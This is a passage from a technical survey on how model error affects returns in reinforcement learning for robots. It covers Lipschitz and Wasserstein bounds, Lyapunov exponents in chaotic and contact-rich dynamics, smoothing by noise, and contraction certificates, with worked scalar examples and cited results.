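### The scalar example again

The proof does not assume bounded rewards, so it applies to the scalar system with cost $|s|$, but it requires a single $\Delta$ for all states. A coefficient error $\delta$ shifts the next state by $\delta |s|$, which is unbounded unless $|s|$ is bounded, so let the states lie between −1 and 1. Then $\Delta = \delta$ for positive $\delta$, and $K = 0.9$.

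| δ | Bound on extra cost | True extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 45.4 | 7.6 |
| 0.10 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| 0.11 | premise fails | 9,991 |

The total variation bound is 99 in every row. The Wasserstein bound shrinks in proportion to the error, but for small errors it is still about ten times too high. It uses the full error $\delta$ at every step, while the actual error $\delta|s|$ shrinks as the controller brings the state toward zero. At $\delta = 0.10$ the perturbed state stays at 1, so the error stays at $\delta$ and the bound is exact. At $\delta = 0.11$ the state leaves the interval and the one-step error soon exceeds 0.11, so the bound no longer applies. The formula would give 99.9, about a hundredth of the true loss of return.

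Anyone using the bound therefore has to show separately that the perturbed system stays in the region where $\Delta$ holds. This is easy in this example, but for a robot it can be as hard as the original problem.

No tighter bound can be derived from $\gamma$, $K$, $K_R$ and $\Delta$ alone. Asadi and colleagues prove this with a linear system that receives a constant push of size $\Delta$ at every step. With $K = 0.9$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, a state that would have rested at 0 drifts to 0.5, and the loss of return is 45.4. A constant push of 0.05 and a 0.05 error in the coefficient have the same $\Delta$, so the bound has to cover the larger of the two losses.

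### Counting errors only where the policy goes

The value bound is easier to read after a small rearrangement. Asadi and colleagues show that value functions computed from a Lipschitz model have a constant of at most

$$L_V = \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K}.$$

In the scalar example this is 9.17, exactly the slope of the true value $9.17|s|$. The bound is then $\gamma L_V \Delta/(1-\gamma)$, because an error of size $\Delta$ at any step lowers the return by at most $L_V\Delta$, and errors can occur at effectively $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

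Dann and colleagues replace the worst error with the errors along the policy's own path. For one policy their argument gives

$$|J - J'| \le \gamma L_V\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, W\!\left(P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\,P'(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\right)\right],$$

where the states and actions come from running the policy in the perturbed environment, and $L_V$ belongs to the nominal one. At $\delta = 0.05$ the perturbed state after $t$ steps is $0.95^t$ and the error there is $0.05 \times 0.95^t$. The discounted errors add up to 0.84, and multiplying by $0.99 \times 9.17$ gives 7.6, the true extra cost. This version also stays exact at $\delta = 0.11$, where the version with a single $\Delta$ failed. The price is that somebody has to know what happens in the perturbed environment, which for a simulator means collecting data on the real machine.

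If the data already exist, Dann and colleagues bound the gap by the average error on the data, multiplied by $\gamma L_V$ and a coverage constant $\kappa$. For each state-action pair, divide the policy's discounted number of visits by the pair's frequency in the data; $\kappa$ is the largest of these ratios. The discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\kappa$ is at least 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If the policy visits a pair missing from the data, $\kappa$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

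To remedy this, they search for such situations deliberately by setting up a second reinforcement learning problem in the real environment, where the reward at each step is the simulator's Wasserstein error. The highest return in this problem, times $\gamma L_V$, bounds the gap between simulated and real value for every policy under consideration. A policy trained on this problem learns to reach the situations where the simulator is most wrong, and the data it collects are used to build the next version of the simulator. This is only an upper bound on the gap, however, and a large error may have no effect on the task. Such errors still earn a high reward, so some of the search may go to them.

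The tests used simulated control tasks, with another simulator standing in for reality. On a pendulum, the learned simulator predicted better in the regions that mattered most but worse elsewhere, and its average error over all states was 0.076, compared with 0.055 for ordinary fitting. In a separate test, Dann and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators and then ran them in the original environment. Those policies came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while policies from conventionally learned simulators failed on three. Learning each simulator took a million steps in the original environment. A physical robot running at 50 steps a second would take more than five hours to complete them, under a policy that steers it towards badly modelled situations.

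### Separate constants for the policy and the dynamics

So far $K$ has described the whole closed loop. With a neural network policy, one can also bound the network and the dynamics separately and then combine the bounds. Let $L_P^s$ be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the state when the action is fixed, $L_P^a$ the constant with respect to the action when the state is fixed, and $L_\pi$ the constant of the policy.

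Take two states a distance $d$ apart. If the robot took the same action in both, the next states would be at most $L_P^s d$ apart. The policy's actions actually differ by up to $L_\pi d$, which moves the next state by up to another $L_P^a L_\pi d$. So

$$K \le L_P^s + L_\pi L_P^a.$$

The reward, if it depends on the action too, has a combined constant $L_R^s + L_\pi L_R^a$ for the same reason. As long as $\gamma(L_P^s + L_\pi L_P^a)$ is below 1, the value function's constant is at most

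$$L_V \le \frac{L_R^s + L_\pi L_R^a}{1 - \gamma\,(L_P^s + L_\pi L_P^a)}.$$

In the scalar example, $L_P^s = 1.1$, $L_P^a = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.2$. Then $L_P^s + L_P^a L_\pi = 1.3$, and $0.99 \times 1.3 = 1.287$, so the condition fails. The true closed-loop factor is $1.1 - 0.2 = 0.9$. A Lipschitz constant measures the size of the policy's reaction but not its direction, so the calculation adds the stabilizing feedback term instead of subtracting it.

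Better algebra can't fix this, because any bound that uses only the three constants must also hold for the policy $u = +0.2s$. That policy has the same constants but pushes the state away from zero, and its closed loop actually grows by a factor of 1.3 per step.

The condition even ranks controllers in the wrong order. The weaker policy $u = -0.05s$ has a combined constant of 1.15, which looks better than the stronger policy's 1.3, but its true factor is 1.05 and its total cost is infinite. No policy can satisfy the condition here, because $0.99 \times 1.1$ is above 1 even without the policy's contribution. The same is true of any machine that falls over quickly enough without control.

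Even when the condition fails, the costs of the two runs can't differ by more than 1 per step, because the states are bounded. With $K = 1.3$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, the error bound passes 1 at the eighth step. The total bound with this limit is 94.8, compared with a true extra cost of 7.6.

Even when the condition holds, the bound can be loose. For $s' = 0.7s + u$ with $u = -0.2s$, the combined constant is 0.9 and the true factor is 0.5. With $\Delta = 0.05$, the bound is 45.4, but it would be 9.8 if computed with the true factor.

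Differentiating the closed loop as one function keeps the signs, so the derivative is $1.1 + 1 \times (-0.2) = 0.9$. For a neural network, this requires bounding the derivative at every state, because checking sampled states gives only a lower bound on the constant. With several state variables, directions also matter. If each step multiplies both position and velocity by 0.9 and then adds the old velocity to the position, every motion eventually dies out, but the ordinary Lipschitz constant is 1.53 because velocity turns into position before it fades. Contraction metrics address this by measuring distance differently.

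### Policies optimized in an approximate model

If a policy is optimal in the simulator, a different argument bounds the loss without requiring a Lipschitz constant for the policy. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity*, study what they call Wasserstein-regular decision processes. For each fixed action, the cost is $L_c$-Lipschitz in the state, the next-state distribution is $L_T$-Lipschitz in the state under Wasserstein distance, and $\gamma L_T$ is below 1. The optimal value function then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_c/(1-\gamma L_T)$.

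$L_\pi$ is not needed for the optimal policy because the best action at one state is also available at its neighbour. Taking that action at the neighbour gives almost the same cost and next state, and the neighbour's own best action does at least as well. The optimal policy can therefore be discontinuous, as with a controller that switches between full throttle and full brake, whose $L_\pi$ is infinite.

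Let $\hat\pi$ be optimal in the simulator from every starting state, and let the costs be the same in the simulator and in reality. One of the bounds that Zhou and colleagues prove is

$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) - J^*_{\text{real}} \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\hat L\, W,$$

where $J^*_{\text{real}}$ is the lowest possible real cost, $\hat L$ is the constant of the simulator's optimal value function, and $W$ is the largest Wasserstein distance between the two dynamics over all states and actions. Only the simulator's value function has to be Lipschitz here, so a smooth simulator can stand in for a less smooth reality. If instead only the real system is known to be regular, the bound has another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which makes it 100 times larger at $\gamma = 0.99$ for the same constants.

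Requiring the policy to be optimal from every starting state also rules out Kara and Yüksel's striped example. They proved that under this requirement the excess cost goes to zero in the limit, and the bounds of Zhou and colleagues give the rate.

The regularity condition fails on the scalar example, since holding the action fixed gives $L_T = 1.1$. But the optimal value can still be Lipschitz, and sometimes we can show this by computing it directly. Suppose states are clipped to the interval from −1 to 1, actions can have size up to 1.2, and the cost is $|s|$ regardless of the action. The best action in the simulator is then $u = -1.1s$, which brings the state to zero in one step. The optimal value is $|s|$, so $\hat L = 1$. If the real coefficient is 1.15, then $W$ is at most 0.05 and the bound on the loss is 9.9. The real loss from $s = 1$ is about 0.05, so the bound is valid and not vacuous,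 but very loose.

Zhou and colleagues also apply their theory to models learned from data. Under mild conditions, sampled data do converge to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance. Their method divides the state space into cells and counts the transitions between them. Before any sampling error, the cells themselves cost up to

$$\frac{2L_c}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\gamma L_T)}\,\times\,\text{(cell width)}.$$

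With $L_c = 1$, $L_T = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 requires cells about 0.00005 wide. A single state variable between −1 and 1 then needs roughly 37,000 cells, and two need more than a billion. The formula is useful for showing that finer grids and more data lead to an optimal policy, but it is of little use for choosing a grid.

### Constants that nobody has bounded

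Many published bounds contain a Lipschitz constant that is assumed to exist. The theorems hold for any value of the constant, but they give a numerical bound only if an upper limit on the constant is known.

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, go further than most by estimating theirs. An encoder network compresses recorded transitions into a short vector that describes the environment, for instance whether the robot is heavy or the joints are stiff. The policy reads this vector along with the state. Training keeps a safety cost, which is separate from the reward, below a limit $d$. After $N$ transitions in the real environment the encoder's estimate is off by $\epsilon(N)$ on average, and the theorem limits the expected safety cost to

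$$d + L_c\,\epsilon(N).$$

$L_c$ is the most that the cost can change per unit change in the vector. Han and Feng estimate it by simulating many environments, dividing the change in cost by the error in the vector for each, and taking a quantile of the ratios. Their analysis requires a high quantile, but their implementation uses the median.

A Lipschitz constant is a maximum slope, which can be far above the median slope. In the scalar example, let the vector be $\delta$ itself, spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.10. The total cost $1/(0.109 - 0.99\delta)$ has a median slope of 139 and a maximum slope of 9,900. The slope is steepest near the point of failure, where a safety bound matters most. Using the median as the constant would suggest that an error of 0.01 in $\delta$ adds at most 1.4 to the cost, but if the designer believes $\delta$ is 0.09 and it is really 0.10, the cost rises from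 50 to 100.

The method still did well in tests. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, Han and Feng ran the policies in new simulated environments, some with parameters outside the training range. Their policy had an average cost of 8.9, compared with 29.6 for a policy trained only on the nominal environment and 35.9 for one trained with domain randomization. It also collected much less reward, 50 compared with 91 and 83. Part of the safety came from a module that makes the policy more cautious while the vector is uncertain. Without that module, the cost was 10.1. These results are good reasons to take the method seriously, but because it uses a median in place of $L_c$, the theorem does not guarantee that any particular robot will stay within the limit.

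### Bounding and constraining a network

An upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant is easy to compute. Asadi and colleagues bound the constant of each operation and multiply the bounds, since the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. Adding a bias has a constant of 1, as does a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, the constant of a weight matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values.

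The product is often much too high. The policy $u = -0.2s$ can be written as a network with two ReLUs:

$$u = -0.2\,\text{ReLU}(s) + 0.2\,\text{ReLU}(-s).$$

The layers have constants of 1 and 0.4, so the bound is 0.4. This is twice the true constant because the calculation counts both ReLUs, although only one is active at a time. For states between −1 and 1, the same policy can be written as $u = 0.2 - 0.2\,\text{ReLU}(s+1)$, which gives a bound of exactly 0.2. So the bound depends on how the weights represent the policy as well as on what the policy does.

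Wide layers can loosen the Lipschitz bound further. For Euclidean distance, Asadi and colleagues bound each layer's constant by the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A layer of 256 units that passes its input through unchanged has a true constant of 1, but this formula gives 16, and three such layers give 4,096. Using the largest singular value of each weight matrix is tighter and would give 1 in both cases.

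Training can also limit the Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value. A gradient penalty adds a term to the training objective when the network's slope at sampled points differs from a target, which encourages a small constant but doesn't guarantee one. Dann and colleagues use these techniques for the network that estimates Wasserstein distance. By duality, that network must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If the constraint restricts the network too much, it misses some of the difference between simulator and reality and underestimates the distance.

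Constraining a network too tightly also makes it less accurate. Asadi and colleagues capped the weights of learned models for two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. They trained policies inside the models and tested them in the original environments. An intermediate cap produced the best policies. Looser caps let prediction errors compound, while the tightest ones left the model unable to fit the dynamics.

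Constraining the *policy*, rather than the model as in that experiment, can make the system impossible to stabilize. In the scalar system, the policy $u = -ks$ gives $s' = (1.1 - k)s$, so the state shrinks only if $k$ is above 0.1. Capping the policy's constant at 0.1 or less to improve the bound therefore rules out every controller that brings the state back to zero. To tolerate a coefficient error of 0.05 as well, $k$ must exceed 0.15.

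## Why Lipschitz bounds fail in chaotic and contact-rich systems

The Lipschitz bounds on the loss of return hold only if $\gamma K$ is below 1, where $K$ is the largest factor by which one step of the closed loop can stretch the distance between two states. Many trained walking policies violate this condition. In some systems, small differences between states grow exponentially over many steps, and in others a single contact turns a tiny difference into a large one.

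### The maximal Lyapunov exponent

Suppose a deterministic closed loop runs twice, from starting states a tiny distance $\delta$ apart. After $t$ steps the distance is roughly $\delta e^{\lambda t}$. The rate $\lambda$ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent:

$$\lambda = \limsup_{t\to\infty}\;\limsup_{\|\Delta_0\|\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\|\Delta_t\|}{\|\Delta_0\|},$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two states at step $t$. For $s' = 0.9s$ the exponent is $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$, and for the unstable $s' = 1.02s$ it is 0.020.

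If $\lambda$ is positive but the states stay in a bounded region, the runs can't separate forever. In a chaotic system they separate, fold back and separate again. (A positive exponent doesn't always mean chaos. A pencil balanced on its tip has one, but it simply falls over.)

The exponent $\lambda$ averages growth over a whole run, while $K$ bounds growth in the worst single step, so $\lambda$ is at most $\ln K$ and can be much lower. In the earlier example with position and velocity, every motion died out and $\lambda$ was $-0.105$, even though $K$ was 1.53.

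### How value depends on the starting state

*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) proves how the smoothness of a policy's value depends on $\lambda$. The theorem covers deterministic policies in deterministic environments. It assumes that the dynamics, policy and cost are Lipschitz on bounded regions, that the states stay in a bounded set, and that, for some constant $K_1$, two runs are never more than $K_1\delta e^{\lambda t}$ apart.

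If $\lambda$ is below $-\ln\gamma$, discounting shrinks later costs faster than the runs separate, and the value is Lipschitz at the starting state. With $K_2$ for the Lipschitz constant of the cost under the policy,

$$|V(s_0') - V(s_0)| \le \frac{K_1K_2}{1-\gamma e^{\lambda}}\,\delta.$$

(The paper prints $1-(\lambda+\ln\gamma)$ in the denominator, but the geometric series in its proof adds up to the expression here.) If $\lambda$ is above $-\ln\gamma$, the theorem guarantees only Hölder continuity, a weaker kind of smoothness:

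$$|V(s_0') - V(s_0)| \le C\,\delta^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda} < 1.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold is 0.01005, which corresponds to differences that grow by about 1% per step.

To find the exponent, the proof splits the sum of discounted cost differences into three parts.

- **Early steps.** The difference at step $t$ is at most of order $\delta(\gamma e^\lambda)^t$. The sum up to step $T$ stays within order $\delta^\alpha$ if $T$ is no more than about $\frac{1-\alpha}{\lambda+\ln\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$.
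- **Late steps.** The costs are bounded, so everything after step $T$ adds at most a constant times $\gamma^T$. This is within order $\delta^\alpha$ once $T$ reaches about $\frac{\alpha}{-\ln\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$.
- **Steps in between.** Neither estimate controls these steps, so their number must not grow as $\delta$ shrinks. The late part therefore has to begin about where the early part ends, which requires $\alpha \le -\ln\gamma/\lambda$.

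At the largest permitted $\alpha$, the early part changes to the late part at about step $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$, which is the time a difference of size $\delta$ takes to grow to size 1.

A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows that no larger exponent is possible in general. The next state equals the action, clipped to the interval from −1 to 1. The policy is $a = \theta s$ with $\theta$ above 1, and the cost is $|s|$. A run that starts at 0 stays there and costs nothing. A run that starts at $\delta$ grows by a factor of $\theta$ per step until it reaches 1, and then pays 1 at every step. Here $\lambda = \ln\theta$, and the total cost is at least $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\delta^{\alpha}$ with the same $\alpha$ as in the theorem. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.1$:

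| Starting distance δ | Steps until the state reaches 1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 70 | 55.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 139 | 27.6 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 208 | 13.8 |
| 10⁻¹² | 277 | 6.9 |

The exponent is about 0.1, so the perturbation must shrink roughly a thousandfold to halve the loss, whereas under a Lipschitz bound it would only need to halve.

The theorem limits how rough the value can be but does not prove that it is rough. Wang and colleagues point out that a constant cost gives a smooth value under any dynamics. Later papers sometimes wrongly cite the theorem as proof that the objective is fractal whenever $\lambda$ exceeds the threshold.

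Ending episodes after a fixed number of steps restores a finite Lipschitz constant, but it can be too large to be useful. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps with $\lambda = 0.1$, differences can grow by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$.

### From starting states to physics

The theorem compares starting states, but it also applies to physical parameters if the parameter becomes part of the state. Let $m$ be the robot's mass and let the enlarged state be $(s, m)$. The mass never changes, so one step is

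$$(s, m) \;\mapsto\; \left(f(s, \pi(s), m),\; m\right).$$

A robot with a different mass is now the same system with a different starting state. If the enlarged system meets the conditions of the theorem and its exponent $\lambda$ is above the threshold, the loss from a mass error $|m'-m|$ is at most $C|m'-m|^{\alpha}$.

The enlarged system has to meet several conditions:

- The next state must depend on the mass in a Lipschitz way.
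- The states must stay in one bounded set for every mass in the range.
- The mass must stay constant during an episode.
- The limit $K_1\delta e^{\lambda t}$ must hold for runs that differ in mass as well as for runs that differ in starting state.

An error in the mass does not decay over time, so the enlarged system's exponent cannot be negative, even if the original closed loop has $\lambda = -0.105$. An exponent of 0 is still below $-\ln\gamma$, so the return can be Lipschitz in the mass.

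The exponent describes tiny changes around one setting, and a larger change can move the system into a different regime. The scalar example has $\lambda = -0.105$ at its nominal coefficient, but the controller fails when the coefficient rises by 0.11.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples, presented as a change of policy, also shows the effect of changed dynamics. The system is $s' = (1-s)a$ with $a = \theta s$, so a motor that delivers 1% more force changes the closed loop exactly as a 1% larger $\theta$ does. Their plots of total cost against $\theta$ therefore also show how cost varies with motor strength, apart from a small term for control effort. In the chaotic range with a discount factor close to 1, the cost fluctuates sharply even within a very small interval of $\theta$.

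### Exponents of trained policies

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents for policies on seven simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a "cheetah" run. They trained three policies from different seeds with each of three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3). They followed perturbations of size $10^{-4}$ from each of 20 starting states for 1,000 steps, rescaling them every 10 steps to keep them small.

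A controller that did nothing had an exponent of 0 on every task, so small differences neither grew nor shrank exponentially, but such a controller earns little reward. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the point-mass and cart tasks, while Dreamer V3 had slightly positive ones. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion.

In one example, a SAC policy controlled the walker from starting states that differed only in torso angle, by $5\times10^{-4}$ degrees in either direction. The runs diverged markedly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied widely.

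To reduce this sensitivity, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to the training of Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined runs. The penalty is the variance among three imagined runs from the same start. The last two columns give the factor by which a perturbation must shrink to halve the Hölder bound at $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Task | λ before | λ after | Factor before | Factor after |
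|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 114,000 | 91 |
| Walker Walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 68,000 | 16,000 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 | 0.024 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks and rose on Cartpole Swingup. Only the point-mass task ended below the threshold of 0.01. With random noise added to the observations, the penalized policies did better than ordinary Dreamer V3 on four of six tasks and about the same on the other two.

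*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) achieved much lower exponents by fine-tuning trained policies. The method picks the best of 128 recorded runs and then rewards the policy only for staying close to that run. For SAC on Humanoid Walk, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003 and the task reward rose slightly. Five of the six SAC exponents ended below 0.01. The results with PPO were less consistent. On Walker Walk, the exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053, which is within the margin of error. PPO's humanoid policies had low exponents, but they had barely learned their tasks, with rewards below 100 out of a possible 1,000.

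Both papers perturbed the robot's state, not its physics. A heavier torso is a different test because it introduces error at every step. But once the extra mass has moved the state slightly off its nominal path, a closed loop with a positive Lyapunov exponent amplifies that difference as it would a direct change to the state. The measurements therefore give good reason to expect small physical changes to alter a walking robot's path, but they do not show how much return it would lose.

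### Contact without chaos

The theorem assumes Lipschitz dynamics, which rules out idealized rigid contact. Suppose a gripper squeezes an object with 10 newtons from each side and the friction coefficient is 0.5. The gripper can support 10 newtons of weight, or about 1.02 kg. If the policy earns 1 per step while it holds the object, its return is 100 at 1.01 kg and close to 0 at 1.03 kg. The return is discontinuous at the threshold, so neither a Lipschitz nor a Hölder bound can apply there, even though the system is not chaotic.

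Walking has similar thresholds. A foot either clears the edge of a step or catches on it, and it either grips the floor or slips. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) traces such discontinuities to the geometry of objects as well as to friction. In one example, a ball thrown slightly too low hits a wall instead of passing over it, so the distance it travels changes abruptly.

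In the standard model of friction, the force reverses the instant the direction of sliding reverses. Many simulators replace this jump with a steep ramp, so that the force changes gradually over a narrow range of speeds. The dynamics then have a Lipschitz constant, but it is inversely proportional to the width of the ramp. Narrower ramps are therefore more realistic but give worse bounds.

Sampling may not reveal the problem. Suh and colleagues show that with few samples, every sampled slope can be zero because none lands on the ramp. They were studying gradients for training, but estimating a Lipschitz constant from sampled slopes carries the same risk. For training, the difficulty may be smaller than it looks. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) reports strong results on differentiable robotics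 tasks from controlling the variance of the gradient estimates, without detecting discontinuities.

### Smoothing by noise

A common reply to these results is that noise in real systems and training policies smooths the *expected* return. Suppose the largest mass the gripper can hold varies between attempts, with a mean of 1.02 kg and a standard deviation of 0.05 kg. The expected return then falls gradually as the object's mass increases, and an error of 10 grams changes it by at most 8. Noise also limits the effect of chaos. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 enters a one-dimensional state at every step and the changed physics shifts the next state by 0.001, the total variation distance between the original and changed next-state distributions is 0.008. By the simulation lemma, the loss is then at most 44 out of 100, however large $\lambda$ is.

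A 0.95 kg object would never fall from a perfectly repeatable grip, but noise in the grip makes it fall in 8% of attempts. Each attempt still ends in either success or failure.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, examine this trade-off for policies that add Gaussian noise to their actions. Averaging over the noise smooths the objective, just as heat spreading through a metal bar evens out its temperature. Too little noise leaves the objective rough, and too much can erase the best solution. When they trained a one-legged hopper to stand, training was stable with noise standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5, but not with 0.005 or 5. In another test, they started from the optimal policy for balancing a simplified quadrotor, whose two propellers must push equally hard. The return dropped after one round of training and never recovered. The quadrotor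 is not chaotic, but its optimum is so narrow that averaging over the noise removed it.

Engineers often switch off the policy's noise after training, so a smoothness guarantee for the noisy policy does not apply to the policy that runs on the robot.

Another approach is to smooth the contact model. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (2022) describes a smoothed contact as a force that acts from a distance. This lets a planner find that moving the hand closer will help, but it also makes objects in the model move before anything touches them. Li and Chou (2026), in *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes*, bound this smoothing error at each step and plan so that every path within the bound stays safe. In tests that included turning a cube in a robot hand, their method violated fewer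 constraints than the baselines. Their proof assumes that separate contacts do not affect one another. The test tasks do not meet this condition exactly, so the certificate there relies partly on a numerical check.

Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, study algorithms that learn the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. They bound how fast this distribution changes with the starting state. Their bound takes the earlier limit on the slope of the value function, $K_R/(1-\gamma K)$, and replaces $K$ with $K_P$, the Lipschitz constant of the next-state distribution under Wasserstein distance. If $\gamma K_P$ is below 1, nearby starting states have similar return distributions, even if individual runs diverge exponentially. They acknowledge that the mean return is then just as smooth, so the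 advantage they claim is more stable training.

They also acknowledge that in a deterministic system $K_P$ is the stretching factor of the dynamics, so the theorem offers nothing new. They expect ordinary noise to make $K_P$ much smaller. But noise added to the next state independently of the robot's state does not reduce it, because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never less than the distance between their means.

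In experiments on four small chaotic systems, the distributional algorithm QR-DQN did little better than its non-distributional counterpart DQN on the two tasks where the controller could suppress the chaos. Its advantage was clearer on the two where a swimmer had to navigate a chaotic flow. PPO, which is also not distributional, learned about five times faster than both and earned the highest return on three of the four tasks.

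### Unpredictable trajectories and unpredictable returns

A chaotic trajectory can still have a predictable return. The system $s' = 4s(1-s)$ has Lyapunov exponent $\lambda = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so two runs that start $10^{-9}$ apart are no closer than unrelated runs after about 30 steps. If the reward at each step is $s$, a worst-case bound must allow for a total difference of up to 74 in the later discounted rewards at $\gamma = 0.99$. But almost all runs have the same long-run distribution of states, with mean ½. Over random starting states, the return has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so the returns of the two runs usually differ by only a few points.

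A positive Lyapunov exponent alone does not show whether a small change in physics will have a small effect on average performance. In *Computational assessment of smooth and rough parameter dependence of statistics*, Śliwiak, Chandramoorthy and Wang (2021) computed long-run averages for a one-dimensional map at 16,001 values of a parameter. The map was chaotic throughout the range, but the averages changed smoothly at low parameter values and oscillated and even jumped at high ones. Randomness helps here too. According to *On spurious detection of linear response and misuse of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem* (2016), there is a mathematical justification for expecting a smooth response in stochastic systems, while some models of the atmosphere and ocean do not respond smoothly.

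Chaos is more serious for a robot when it can cause a fall than when it only changes the timing of steps. Young and Pugeault (2024) found that Dreamer V3's cart policies moved chaotically, but their rewards converged after a perturbation because the pole stayed in a region that earned high reward. On the walker and cheetah tasks, both the motion and the rewards diverged. Two runs with diverging rewards can still earn similar totals if they are only out of step. But when Young and Pugeault varied the size of one small perturbation to a walking policy that did well on average, some runs earned far less than others. A policy that does well at two neighbouring test settings may therefore still do badly at settings between them.

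## Contraction and Lyapunov certificates for learned controllers

In the scalar system $s' = 0.9s$, the difference between two trajectories shrinks by 10% per step, whereas in a chaotic system small differences grow. This shrinkage limits how far changed dynamics can move the state from its nominal trajectory. Suppose the change adds a disturbance of at most 0.05 to every step. If the nominal and perturbed runs start from the same state, the gap between them never exceeds 0.5, because at that size the 10% shrinkage removes 0.05, the most that the disturbance can add. This bound holds for any number of steps and does not depend on the discount factor.

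In control theory, an error tube is the region around the nominal run that the perturbed run cannot leave. Contraction theory gives these tubes for nonlinear systems with many state variables. Lyapunov functions, an older tool, show that a system settles at one particular state. Either can serve as a certificate for a learned policy if someone checks the conditions for that policy's weights.

### The contraction condition

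Most papers on contraction use continuous time, where the closed loop is $\dot{x} = f(x)$ and $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state. A tiny gap $\delta x$ between two trajectories changes at the rate $A(x)\,\delta x$, where $A(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$.

The contraction metric $M(x)$ is a positive definite matrix that defines the squared length of a gap as $\delta x^\top M\,\delta x$. It can give some directions more weight than others, and the weights can vary with the state. The squared length changes at the rate

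$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\delta x^\top M\,\delta x\right) = \delta x^\top\left(A^\top M + MA + \dot{M}\right)\delta x.$$

The first two terms come from the change in the gap, and $\dot{M}$ comes from the change in the metric as the state moves. The contraction condition is

$$A^\top M + MA + \dot{M} + \alpha M \preceq 0,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. If this holds at every state for some $\alpha > 0$, every squared length shrinks at a rate of at least $\alpha$, so every length shrinks at a rate of at least $\alpha/2$.

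Now let $R$ be the distance between a nominal and a perturbed trajectory, measured along the shortest path under $M$, and let the disturbance have size at most $d$. Over a short time $dt$, first let both states follow the nominal dynamics. This shortens $R$ by at least $(\alpha/2)R\,dt$. Then shift the perturbed state by the disturbance, a move of at most $d\,dt$. If the eigenvalues of $M$ lie between $m_{\min}$ and $m_{\max}$ at every state, this adds at most $\sqrt{m_{\max}}\,d\,dt$ to $R$. Together,

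$$\dot{R} \le -\frac{\alpha}{2}R + \sqrt{m_{\max}}\,d.$$

$R$ therefore stops growing by the time it reaches $2\sqrt{m_{\max}}\,d/\alpha$. Dividing by $\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ converts it to ordinary distance, so two trajectories that start together stay within

$$\frac{2d}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{m_{\max}}{m_{\min}}}$$

of each other forever. If they start apart, the initial gap adds a term that decays like $e^{-\alpha t/2}$.

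Changing the metric gives contraction in the earlier example, where position and velocity both shrink by 10% per step but the old velocity adds to the position. In ordinary distance, one step can stretch a gap by a factor of 1.53. If one unit of velocity counts as much as ten units of position, which corresponds to eigenvalues of 1 and 100, every gap shrinks by at least 4.9% per step. However, the new metric also multiplies the tube radius by $\sqrt{m_{\max}/m_{\min}}$, here 10. For a disturbance of 0.01 per step, the discrete-time tube has a radius of $10 \times 0.01/0.0486 = 2.06$. A constant push of 0.01 on the velocity eventually moves the position by 1.0, so the tube is about twice as wide as that push requires.

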